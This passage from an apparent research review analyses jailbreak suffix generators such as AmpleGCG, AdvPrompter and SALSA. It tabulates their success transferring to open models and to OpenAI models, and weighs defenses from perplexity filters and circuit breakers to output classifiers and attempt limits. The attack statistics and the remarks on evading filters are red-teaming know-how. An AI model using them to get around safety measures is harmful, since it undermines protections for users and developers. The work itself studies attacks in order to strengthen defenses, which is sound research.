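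The answer depends on how narrow the changes to the model are. A change that makes the model refuse everything would stop every suffix and give a count of one, so each change has to leave answers to harmless requests intact. Ben-Tov and colleagues located the mechanism by blocking all attention from the suffix to the template tokens, but this is also too broad because it nearly deletes the suffix. Their milder intervention, which only weakened the strongest of these links, is more useful here. The attacks that still worked may exploit a second weakness, or they may just be stronger. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control, because many suffixes fail after almost any disturbance.

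The decoding experiment would suit this test because both decoding methods use the same generator and attack the same target. Beam search produces 32 successful suffixes per request and group beam search produces 11, and the test could show whether group beam search nevertheless finds more weaknesses.

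## Transfer to models the generator was not trained on

An attacker targeting a commercial chatbot usually has to train the generator on suffixes found for other models, because GCG needs the target's parameters. Ball and colleagues distinguish this transfer between models from transfer between requests, where a suffix found for one request works on another request to the same model. Tests of generators often involve both kinds of transfer, because the requests and the target model are new to the generator.

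Generators work well on new requests. AmpleGCG-Plus was trained on suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat. On that model, it succeeded on 96% of the MaliciousInstruct requests with 100 suffixes per request and on all of them with 200, under Kumar and colleagues' two-judge rule. The new requests need not resemble those used in training. In Ball and colleagues' data for four open models, the similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix found for one worked on the other.

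With a new model, success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the source and the target.

### From Llama-2 to Vicuna, but not back

Liao and Sun trained one generator on suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat and another on suffixes for Vicuna-7B. They tested each on the other's source model and on Mistral-7B, which was new to both. They used the same 100 AdvBench requests and two judges as in their main test. For comparison, they tested the pool of universal suffixes saved from one GCG search on each source model.

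| Attack | Source model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG, 100 suffixes | Llama-2-7B-Chat | source | 57% | 87% |
| AmpleGCG, 100 suffixes | Vicuna-7B | 0% | source | 92% |
| Universal pool, 257 suffixes | Llama-2-7B-Chat | source | 19% | 93% |
| Universal pool, 88 suffixes | Vicuna-7B | 0% | source | 68% |

The Llama-2 generator succeeded on 93% of the same requests against its source model, so the drop to 57% on Vicuna-7B comes from the change of model alone. The generator still succeeded three times as often on Vicuna-7B as the universal pool, which reached 19%, and it used fewer than half as many attempts. This is the paper's best evidence that a generator transfers better than a universal search. The generator had no such lead on Mistral-7B, where high scores are weak evidence of transfer because even a single AutoDAN prompt per request, found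 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, succeeded on 83%.

The 0% for the Vicuna generator is a strong negative result because the generator made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, and none of the 10,000 replies passed both judges.

Other experiments have found similar asymmetries. Ball and colleagues observed that suffixes for Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B, which has weaker safety training, than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG on five open models for 100 AdvBench requests and tested the suffixes on every model, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the success rates for one GCG suffix per request.

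| Source model | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

Suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat had some success on all four other models, while no suffix from those models worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

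Liao and Sun conjecture that Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-Chat have very different data distributions because they were trained differently, but they did not test this. Vicuna's developers gave it only superficial fine-tuning on text from ChatGPT, whereas Meta put Llama-2-7B-Chat through repeated rounds of red-teaming (attacks by its own testers) and reinforcement learning. Different distributions would explain why suffixes transfer poorly between the two models. They would not by themselves explain why transfer works better in one direction, since the distance between the distributions is the same both ways.

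A difference in strength would explain the asymmetry better, though only in part. If Llama-2-7B-Chat takes a stronger suffix to overcome than Vicuna-7B does, suffixes that work on Llama-2 should also work on Vicuna, while most of Vicuna's suffixes would be too weak for Llama-2. But if strength were all that mattered, the Llama-2 generator should have done at least as well on Vicuna-7B as on its own source model, and it did not. Some of what makes a suffix work must therefore be specific to the model. Eddoubi and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B support this. GCG succeeded about as often on Qwen2.5-7B as on Llama-2-7B-Chat when it searched on each directly, yet hardly any suffix transferred between them.

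*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GCG suffixes did not transfer reliably to models trained by preference optimization, such as Llama-2 and Gemma, even when the suffixes were optimized on another such model. Suffixes optimized on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. This is evidence that similar safety training is not enough for transfer. However, two of three suffixes that GCG had optimized on both Llama-2 models produced no harmful replies from either, so GCG may have found little that could transfer.

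SALSA's 96% on Llama-2-13B-Chat seems to contradict that finding, because its training suffixes come from Gemma, Qwen and Llama-3.1 models. The number of attempts could explain much of the difference. One SALSA suffix succeeded on only 5% of requests, which would count as a failure to transfer in a test with a few fixed suffixes. But AmpleGCG's Vicuna generator also had 100 attempts per request and never succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so extra attempts cannot make up for every choice of source model.

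### Suffixes that work on several source models

For their attacks on commercial models, Liao and Sun collected new training suffixes from four source models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco. They used GCG to search for suffixes that lowered the loss on all four, then discarded any that failed on at least one. This left 23,420 request-suffix pairs covering 140 requests. Both counts are less than half of those for Llama-2-7B-Chat alone.

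The filter is meant to remove suffixes that exploit a quirk of one model. In a made-up example, 10% of the suffixes that work on model A exploit a weakness that all models share. The other 90% exploit a quirk of A and work on any other model only 10% of the time. A suffix from this set then works on a new model 19% of the time. If each suffix also has to work on three more models, and the quirk-based suffixes succeed on each independently, the share of suffixes that exploit the common weakness rises to

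$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.1^3}\approx 99\%.$$

The result depends on how different the source models are. If the three extra models are close relatives of A, a suffix that exploits A's quirk might work on each of them 80% of the time. The share after filtering is then only

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.8^3}\approx 18\%.$$

Vicuna and Guanaco both descend from Meta's Llama models, so success on all four is weaker evidence of a common weakness than success on four unrelated models would be.

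Liao and Sun also trained a generator on suffixes that worked on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. With 100 suffixes, it jailbroke each model on 99% of requests, and they suggest that a single generator might eventually work on any model. These results show that one generator can learn to attack two models, but they don't measure transfer because both were source models. On Mistral-7B, the only new model tested, the success rate was 94%, barely above the 92% for a generator trained on Vicuna suffixes alone.

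### Closed models

All the closed models in the table below come from OpenAI. Liao and Sun used 50 AdvBench requests, as did Kumar and colleagues, while Rajput and Subramanyam used 100.

| Generator | Target and version | Attempts per request | Judges | ASR | Test by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 200 | four, plus a human check | 74% | Liao and Sun |
| AmpleGCG | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 200 | four, plus a human check | 92% | Liao and Sun |
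| AmpleGCG | GPT-4, June 2023 | 200 | four, plus a human check | 6% | Liao and Sun |
| AmpleGCG | GPT-4, June 2023 | 400 | four, plus a human check | 12% | Liao and Sun |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | GPT-4, June 2023 | 200 | HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 | 12% | Kumar and colleagues |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 200 | HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 | 18% | Kumar and colleagues |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 200 | HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 | 24% | Kumar and colleagues |
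| AdvPrompter | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 200 | HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 | 4% | Kumar and colleagues |
| AmpleGCG-Plus, Llama-2 suffixes | GPT-4o | 100 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1% | Rajput and Subramanyam |
| AmpleGCG-Plus, Vicuna and Guanaco added | GPT-4o | 100 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 22% | Rajput and Subramanyam |
| SALSA | GPT-4o | 100 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 45% | Rajput and Subramanyam |

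GPT-3.5 is an easy target. SALSA succeeded on 99% of requests to it and AmpleGCG-Plus on 98%, but these scores are weak evidence of the generators' quality. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved version of GCG that found one universal suffix on Vicuna-7B, and this suffix alone succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The suffix had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini models.

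AmpleGCG succeeded on three of 50 requests to GPT-4 (6%), and on six (12%) with 400 attempts per request. A pool of 140 universal GCG suffixes succeeded on one. Liao and Sun expect the rate to keep rising with more attempts. Both AmpleGCG figures are consistent with every request having the same chance of success, about one in 3,200 per attempt. At that rate, succeeding on half the requests would take about 2,200 attempts each, or more if some requests are harder than others. A judge that wrongly accepted one harmless reply in 3,200 could produce the same figures, so it matters that Liao and Sun also read the replies the judges had accepted.

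The evidence that AmpleGCG-Plus transfers better than AmpleGCG is weak. With 200 attempts on GPT-4, it succeeded on six requests instead of three. On GPT-4o the rates were 18% and 16%, a difference of one request. Kumar and colleagues claim that it more than tripled the success rate on GPT-4, from 6% to 22%, but that result comes from a variant that adds a fixed phrase to every suffix. In Liao and Sun's test with 400 attempts, adding the phrase lowered AmpleGCG's rate from 12% to 8%, so the phrase does not always raise the success rate.

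AdvPrompter's developers, Paulus and colleagues, trained it against Vicuna-13B, then tested it on several open models, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They used 104 requests, with one and with ten attempts at each, and judged the replies with a phrase list. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted all the methods they tested. On the other models, AdvPrompter outperformed the universal suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN, most clearly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

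Those results are compatible with the 4% success rate that Kumar and colleagues measured for AdvPrompter on GPT-4o. A universal GCG suffix scored 0% on GPT-4 in Liao and Sun's test, so an attack can beat it and still rarely succeed. The two teams also used different judges, and phrase lists tend to overstate the success of readable suffixes.

### Whether mixed sources explain SALSA's lead

Rajput and Subramanyam attribute SALSA's 45% on GPT-4o to its mix of training suffixes, from which they expect the generator to learn what the three source families have in common.

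SALSA is more fairly compared with the 22% than with the 1%. The 1% comes from a version of AmpleGCG-Plus trained only on Llama-2 suffixes, which Rajput and Subramanyam call the default configuration. But Kumar and colleagues had used suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco for their own attacks on commercial models.

The 1% score for the Llama-2 version of AmpleGCG-Plus makes it unlikely that judging errors explain SALSA's result. If gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrongly accepted 0.6% of harmless replies, 100 attempts per request would produce a success rate of about 45% without any real successes. This version of AmpleGCG-Plus had the same judge and the same number of attempts, so it should also have scored about 45%. Judging errors could still explain SALSA's result if its suffixes lead GPT-4o to write harmless replies that are harder to judge.

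The rise from 1% to 22% is also the best evidence that the choice of source models affects transfer, because both versions of AmpleGCG-Plus have the same architecture and take the request as input. A gap of 21 points on 100 requests is too large to attribute to chance, though the additional source models may also have changed the amount of training data.

This result suggests that suffixes from well-defended models do not always transfer best. Llama-2-7B-Chat was the best source for most of the open targets in Eddoubi and colleagues' experiment, but Llama-2 suffixes almost never worked on GPT-4o, and adding suffixes from weaker models helped. One possible explanation is that Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies, shares some weaknesses with OpenAI's models. Nobody has tested this, and SALSA did better without using Vicuna as a source.

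SALSA's 23-point lead over the stronger AmpleGCG-Plus is harder to interpret because the two generators also differ in architecture, in whether they read the request, and in the size and selection of their training sets. AmpleGCG-Plus trained only on suffixes that worked on all of its source models, while GCG optimized each of SALSA's training suffixes on only one model.

Rajput and Subramanyam's control experiment, which reused SALSA's training suffixes at random, removes some of these differences. It scored 32%, 10 points above AmpleGCG-Plus and 13 below SALSA. The mixture of sources cannot by itself explain the 13-point gap, because the control used the same mixture. It could explain the 10-point gap, but so could other differences between the SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus training sets, or the fact that the control reuses suffixes while AmpleGCG-Plus generates them. With 100 requests, the 95%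 confidence intervals for AmpleGCG-Plus (22%) and the control (32%) also overlap.

About three quarters of the suffixes in the corpus come from Gemma-2-2B, which Ben-Tov and colleagues had used for their main analysis. They searched for only 100 suffixes on each of the other two models. Rajput and Subramanyam acknowledge this imbalance and leave its effect to future work. If Gemma's suffixes alone worked as well on GPT-4o as the full corpus, the suffixes from the other two models would not be improving transfer to it.

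One could test Rajput and Subramanyam's explanation directly, without training a generator, by drawing 100 suffixes from each family and another 100 from an even mixture, then trying each set on GPT-4o with the same requests and judge. Even the smallest family, with 113 suffixes, is large enough. Each set would require 10,000 replies, as many as the control experiment did. To support the explanation, the mixture would have to beat the best single family, not just the average of the three.

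### The age of the targets

The closed models in these tests were all more than two years old by October 2026. The earliest GPT-3.5 version dates from March 2023, and the newest target, GPT-4o-mini, dates from July 2024.

Newer models are not always harder to attack. AmpleGCG succeeded 92% of the time on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, compared with 74% on the June 2023 version. Liao and Sun suspect that OpenAI sacrificed safety for capability, but comparing two versions cannot establish the reason.

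SALSA scored 100% on open models including two from 2025, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B, whose families were not in its training data. Rajput and Subramanyam conclude that recent safety training does not by itself defeat the attack, but this evidence is weaker because they did not test the requests without a suffix.

None of the papers on AmpleGCG, AmpleGCG-Plus, AdvPrompter and SALSA tests transfer to a closed model released in 2025 or 2026. GASP and AutoInject, described earlier, attacked closed models from 2025 with some success. But both can learn from the target's replies, so their main results do not measure transfer from other models.

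The closest evidence on newer closed models comes from suffixes found by search and used for prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B and tested them on seven other models, using a subset of 20 task pairs. On Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, suffixes optimized for a single task succeeded 24.4% of the time and universal ones 29.6%. Both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, single-task suffixes succeeded 1.9% of the time and universal ones 7.7%.

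These low rates do not establish how well suffix generators would work on current commercial systems. If every task had a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed on 63% of tasks. If instead only 1% of tasks were vulnerable, the rate would stay at 1% however many suffixes the attacker tried. Prompt injection also has a different goal from making a model answer a harmful request.

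## What generators imply for defenses

A developer who learns of a universal suffix can block it. Liao and Sun argue that a generator takes this remedy away, because it writes hundreds of suffixes for a request within seconds and is therefore "more challenging to defend" against. Their conclusion needs four premises:

1. For each request, many different suffixes make the target model comply.
2. The defense recognizes only the suffixes it was fitted to.
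3. The generator writes suffixes outside that set.
4. The attacker can afford enough attempts to find a suffix that works.

The novelty of a generated suffix doesn't affect a defense that responds to a property all adversarial suffixes share. Limiting an attacker's attempts also makes it matter much less how many suffixes a generator can produce.

There is good evidence that generators can produce many working suffixes per request, at least against undefended models. About 11 of AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes work on an average request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, so a defense that stops most working suffixes can still fail. If it stops each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, at least one of the 11 gets through with a probability of $1-0.9^{11}$, or 69%. If it stops each with a probability of 99%, the chance that at least one gets through is still 10%.

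The table gives the answer to each premise for six defenses, as far as the published evidence allows one.

| Defense | Many suffixes still work | It recognizes only what it was fitted to | New suffixes get through | The attacker can afford the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Perplexity filter | readable ones, probably | no | readable ones, probably | yes |
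| Random changes to the input | unknown | no | unknown | unknown |
| Circuit breakers | very few | partly | rarely | for a few requests |
| Classifier on outputs | unknown | partly | unknown | yes, unless it misses very little |
| Limit on attempts | yes | no | yes | no |

### Blocklists and perplexity filters

A generator completely defeats a blocklist of known suffixes because it can produce new ones that aren't on the list. But an attacker hardly needs a generator for this. A single GCG search produces thousands of working suffixes for each request it breaks. Most are near copies of one another, but each blocklist entry stops only the exact string it lists.

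A developer with a copy of the generator could do somewhat better. Group beam search is deterministic, so the same generator with the same settings produces the same suffixes for the same request. The developer could list these suffixes in advance, but only for requests whose exact wording they foresee.

A perplexity filter rejects messages whose perplexity is above a threshold. Liao and Sun measured perplexity with the target model and set the threshold at the highest value among the plain requests, so the filter lets all of those requests through. The table combines their results on Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without the filter. AutoDAN here is the genetic search by Liu and colleagues, which produces readable prompts.

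| Attack | Attempts per request | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt GCG, full record | about 192,000 | 16% | 0% | 3,997 |
| Universal GCG, saved pool | 257 | 94% | 0% | 4,231 |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93% | 0% | 4,158 |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 40% | 42% | 22 |

The perplexity filter stopped all of AmpleGCG's raw output. It also stopped every successful suffix among the roughly 19 million candidates that the per-prompt searches recorded for the 100 requests. Generating more suffixes of the same kind doesn't help against such a filter, because they are all improbable and the filter rejects improbable suffixes whether or not it has seen them before. However, researchers have reported ways to get gibberish suffixes past perplexity filters.

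These results don't show how many legitimate messages the filter would reject. Its threshold is based on short English commands, but people also send chatbots code, tables, misspelled text and messages in many languages. A developer would have to raise the threshold to let these through. AmpleGCG's average perplexity is far enough above the threshold to allow this, but some of its suffixes may fall far below that average and could then pass the filter.

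The perplexity filter did not reduce AutoDAN's success rate, and it would probably have little effect on AdvPrompter's readable suffixes either. Paulus and colleagues conclude that perplexity filters can't detect these suffixes, but they infer this from the suffixes' perplexity and did not test a filter. They measured perplexity with Llama-2-7B, so their figures are not comparable with Liao and Sun's.

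| Target model | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 7 | 8 | 99,782 |
| Vicuna-7B | 12 | 13 | 91,473 |
| Mistral-7B | 42 | 40 | 114,190 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87 | 159 | 106,375 |

AdvPrompter's suffixes have perplexity hundreds to thousands of times lower than GCG's, but they are harder to read when the target model is more resistant. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, AdvPrompter succeeds far more often with a warm start than without one, but its suffixes have almost twice the perplexity. Kumar and colleagues also found that its suffixes against this model can look unnatural. A strict filter might therefore catch some of the suffixes aimed at the models that are already hardest to attack.

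### Random changes to the input

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of the user's message, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and collects the target's reply to every copy. If most replies are refusals, the user gets a refusal. The changes should disrupt a gibberish suffix, which depends on its exact characters, but leave an ordinary question understandable.

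Like a perplexity filter, this defense does not need to have seen the suffix before. It would work better against a generator whose suffixes tolerate fewer changes. In a simplified example, the defense makes ten copies of the prompt, replaces each token in each copy with a probability of 10%, and returns a compliant reply only if at least six copies produce one. A 20-token suffix has a $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, chance of staying intact in a given copy. If any change ruins it, a suffix that works without the defense gets through 0.04% of the time. If it tolerates one changed token, each copy has a 39% chance of working, and the suffix gets through 15% of the time.

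Suppose a generator's suffixes work 5% of the time on the undefended target. In the first case, the generator would succeed about once in 46,000 attempts. In the second case, 100 attempts per request would succeed on more than half of all requests, provided the requests are equally hard.

In Mu and colleagues' pruning experiments, nearly every token of a suffix contributed to the attack, which suggests that suffixes are fragile. But those experiments removed tokens, and random replacement may damage a suffix more or less than removal does. Readable suffixes should be less fragile, since people and language models can usually understand a sentence with a misspelled word. Kumar and colleagues mention SmoothLLM among existing defenses but did not test their generator against it. SmoothLLM also requires a lot of computation, because the service has to generate ten replies to every message, including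 harmless ones.

### Circuit breakers

In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that teaches the target model to divert its internal activations when they start to resemble those that accompany harmful content. The model then fails to continue, however the prompt was worded, so new suffixes would seem to have no advantage.

Kumar and colleagues applied this training to Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked the resulting model with AmpleGCG-Plus, using 200 suffixes per request. The generator succeeded on none of the 100 test requests. When they extended the test to all 520 AdvBench requests, the generator succeeded on 10. Across those 10 requests, 65 suffixes worked, and 43 of them were not in the generator's training data.

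The two results are consistent. No successes in 100 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.6%, and the other result, 10 of 520, is 1.9%. All ten broken requests must come from the 420 outside the test set, and the generator's training suffixes came from 318 of those. The generator may therefore do better on requests it was trained on, though all ten would fall outside the test set by chance about 12% of the time.

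With circuit breakers, 65 of 104,000 attempts succeeded, or one in 1,600. Without them, about one in 20 succeeds under Kumar and colleagues' two-judge rule, so the defense made success about 80 times rarer. The 65 successes fell on only 10 different requests, whereas they would have fallen on about 61 if every request had been equally vulnerable. This generator may therefore fail on most requests even with many more attempts. The concentration is also evidence against random judging errors as the explanation, since those would have been spread across about 61 requests too. However, a judge that repeatedly misclassifies the replies to a few particular requests could still have produced some of the successes.

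Kumar and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers are poor at detecting harmful activations unlike those in their training data, and that new suffixes produce such activations. That 43 of the suffixes were new is weak evidence for this. The other 22 were already in the generator's training data, and if those 22 were enough to break the same ten requests, reusing old suffixes would have worked as well as generating new ones. A new suffix may also exploit the same weakness as an old one. Comparing the activations that successful and failed suffixes produce would test the hypothesis directly.

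The experiment probably understates what a generator could do, because AmpleGCG-Plus was trained on suffixes that worked on the undefended model. Kumar and colleagues propose training a generator on suffixes that work on a model with circuit breakers. Gathering those suffixes would take many more searches if GCG succeeds as rarely as their generator did.

Models with circuit breakers also refuse harmless requests more often, according to a finding by Thompson and Sklar (2024) that Kumar and colleagues cite. Kumar and colleagues think many proposed defenses reduce a model's usefulness too much for real deployment.

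### Classifiers on outputs

A service can also run each reply through a separate classifier model and withhold the harmful ones. The classifier does not have to read the suffix, because the attacker wants a reply with the requested content no matter how many new suffixes the generator writes. The classifier can fail if its training data lack a kind of harmful reply, or if the suffix makes the target model write its answer in an unusual form.

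Published success rates don't measure how well an attack works against a system that screens replies with a classifier. Researchers use classifiers as judges and count a reply as a success only if the judge flags it. If the system used the same classifier to screen replies, it would withhold every one of those successes, and the measured attack success rate would be zero. The danger is harmful replies that the classifier misses, and counting them requires a different judge or a human reader.

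A guard's miss rate matters more when the attacker makes many attempts. If 5% of attempts produce a harmful reply and the guard has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, then 0.25% of attempts succeed. With 100 attempts per request, the attacker succeeds on about 22% of requests, compared with more than 99% without the guard. If the guard always misses the same kinds of reply, further attempts help less on most requests and more on a few. The disagreements between judges described earlier suggest that some classifiers would miss more than 5% of harmful replies.

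A guard also takes computation. The HarmBench classifier has 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the 7-billion-parameter targets in most of these experiments. Classifying a reply is faster than generating one, but a guard has to classify every reply to every user. Its mistakes on harmless replies also affect honest users.

Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider systems in which an additional model guards the target's input and output. The nearest recent evidence comes from prompt injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language-model agent that revises its attacks over hundreds of rounds based on the target's replies. The agent made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. All the defenses that depended on the model's own behaviour eventually failed. Output filtering,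 in which program code checks each reply before the user sees it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

With zero leaks in 15,000 attacks, the true leak rate is below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, at least for attacks like those in the test. But an application's developer knows which secrets to protect and can check for them, while there is no comparable list of harmful replies. A classifier for harmful replies has to judge meaning, so it will make more mistakes than a check for known text.

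The same tests included three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings. All three leaked every secret, Gemini and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds and Claude after more than ten. The attacks were not suffixes, and leaking a secret is different from answering a harmful request. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that safety training alone protects models deployed in 2026 against a persistent attacker.

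### Limits on attempts

The remaining defense is to limit an attacker's attempts. Rajput and Subramanyam measured a 5% success rate per attempt for SALSA on Llama-2-13B-Chat. At that rate, three attempts would succeed with a probability of $1-0.95^3$, or 14%. Against GPT-4o, SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests with 100 attempts each. Three attempts would succeed on only about 2% of requests if all were equally hard, and on more if a few easy requests account for most of the successes.

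A generator's speed doesn't help an attacker get around a limit on attempts, because the limit applies to sending suffixes rather than writing them. A tight limit even favours the older attack, GCG. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best universal GCG suffix broke 39% of Liao and Sun's test requests in one attempt, whereas three AmpleGCG suffixes, each with the average success rate, would break at most about 16%. A blocklist doesn't work against a generator but can stop the best-known universal suffixes, so attempt limits and blocklists, the two defenses that need the fewest resources, complement each other.

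A fixed limit would annoy honest users, who also rephrase questions and try again. Monitoring is a milder alternative, in which the service blocks an account once its messages look like an attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the monitor detects each failed attempt with probability $d$, the attacker succeeds before the account is blocked with probability

$$P=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

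At $p=5\%$, a monitor that detects one in ten failed attempts reduces the attacker's chance of success to 34%, and one that detects half of them reduces it to 9.5%. If circuit breakers have already lowered $p$ to one in 1,600, even the weaker monitor reduces the attacker's chance to less than 1%.

Suffix attacks should be easy to notice because the request stays the same in every attempt and only the ending changes. At a 5% success rate, the log of 100 attempts contains about 95 failures, mostly refusals. A monitor could look for repeated requests without understanding the suffixes. An attacker with many accounts can spread the attempts among them, so a limit on attempts per account makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. How much harder depends on how difficult it is to open an account and whether the service compares messages across accounts.

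Research on generators provides little evidence about such measures, because the experiments assume that the attacker can keep trying. In their test on GPT-4o, Rajput and Subramanyam made as many as 10,000 attempts, up to 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Any monitoring by OpenAI evidently did not stop them before they had a result. They may have used an account with research access or spread the attempts over a long time, so ordinary users might face stricter limits.

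### Training the target on generated suffixes

Developers can use generators too, because safety training needs examples of attacks. Kumar and colleagues note that adversarial training works only at a large scale, so a fast source of attacks is valuable. They also point out that developers collect safety data mainly in natural language, which leaves gibberish largely uncovered.

Paulus and colleagues tried this with AdvPrompter. For Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, they took the generator that worked best against each model, had it write 2,000 adversarial prompts, and fine-tuned the model to refuse them. They then repeated the attack with the same generator. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

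| Target model | Held-out ASR, 1 attempt | Held-out ASR, 6 attempts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, before | 43.3% | 81.8% | 47.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, after | 0.9% | 3.8% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 58.7% | 93.3% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B, after | 0.0% | 1.9% | 59.1% |

The fine-tuning made the generator nearly useless, even on requests not used in training, and the models lost almost no knowledge as measured by a multiple-choice test. But such a test is weak evidence about whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests. That is a real risk because every fine-tuning example ended in a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse any message that ends with something like a readable suffix, and honest users write such messages too.

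The way Paulus and colleagues counted successes may also make the fine-tuned models look more robust than they are. By default, they counted an attack as failed if the reply contained a phrase from a list of refusals, and the fine-tuning taught the models to write such phrases. A reply that apologizes and then complies would count as a failed attack. Using a judge that reads the whole reply would show how often this happened.

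After retraining, AdvPrompter recovered to about a third of its original success rate. This is a much fairer measure of robustness than the table, since a real attacker would also adapt. On Vicuna-7B, it means the defense prevents about two thirds of the previously successful attacks, rather than nearly all of them. Paulus and colleagues stopped after one cycle of attack and defense, and they do not report attacking the fine-tuned models with any other method.

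Rajput and Subramanyam propose something similar for SALSA, though only as a future extension. The generator would supply candidates, and a pipeline would keep the new and valid ones, test them on the current model, and add a selection to that model's safety training. They hope this would extend coverage beyond what the original searches found. The gain may be small, because SALSA can reproduce only patterns present in its training suffixes, a limitation they acknowledge, and reusing those suffixes at random accounted for most of its success on GPT-4o.

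### Training attacker and defender together

Several groups have since taken up the idea of repeated cycles. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training a generative attacker in rounds against Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each of which learns from the attacks. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, three of whom had worked on AdvPrompter, argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) that such alternation is inefficient and can be unstable. Their method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and the defending model at the same time.

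The attacker $\rho$ rewrites a request $x$ as a new message $a$, and the defender $\pi$ answers it with a reply $r$. Each has its own objective:

$$\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{att}}(x,a,r)-\beta\log\frac{\rho(a\mid x)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\Big] \qquad \max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\text{def}}(x,a,r)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(r\mid a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid a)}\Big]$$

The terms with $\beta$ keep both models close to their starting versions, $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The rewards come from a language model that picks the better of two candidates. Language models do this more reliably than they assign scores.

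Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue that giving the attacker the defender's reward with the sign reversed would make the attacker's task too easy. The defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and meet harmful ones with safe, related information. If any failure to do so earned a reward, the attacker could simply provoke gibberish. They therefore reward the attacker for making the defender confuse the two classes, by complying with a harmful request or turning away a harmless one. They also rule out rewritten messages that change the meaning of the request, a fault that had inflated some of AdvPrompter's scores.

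The attacker also tries to provoke needless refusals, so a defender that refuses everything does badly. AdvPrompter's fine-tuning had no such safeguard against over-refusal. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues report that their defender is more helpful and more resistant than earlier defenders, including under strong adaptive attacks.

That resistance applies to attacks in natural language. The $\beta$ term heavily penalizes the attacker for improbable text, so gibberish suffixes hardly ever appear in the defender's training. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues accept this and leave other attacks to perplexity classifiers. This division is sensible because a perplexity filter catches AmpleGCG's raw output but misses AdvPrompter's readable suffixes. But the defense against gibberish then depends entirely on a filter that attackers have already bypassed.

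Another design uses one model as both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents this method, Self-RedTeam, with a theoretical guarantee. If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the defender answers every attack safely, as judged by a reward model. Training must therefore reach the equilibrium and the reward model must be accurate, which are both hard to achieve, and the defender may still fail wherever the reward model is wrong. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues make the more basic objection that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender.

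### Why robustness to one generator may not carry over

Let $J(q)$ again be the share of requests on which suffix $q$ succeeds, now against the fine-tuned model, and $\mathrm{Succ}(p)$ its average over suffixes drawn from a distribution $p$. If $p$ describes the generator used for training and $p'$ some other attack, then

$$\mathrm{Succ}(p') \;\le\; \max_q \frac{p'(q)}{p(q)}\;\mathrm{Succ}(p).$$

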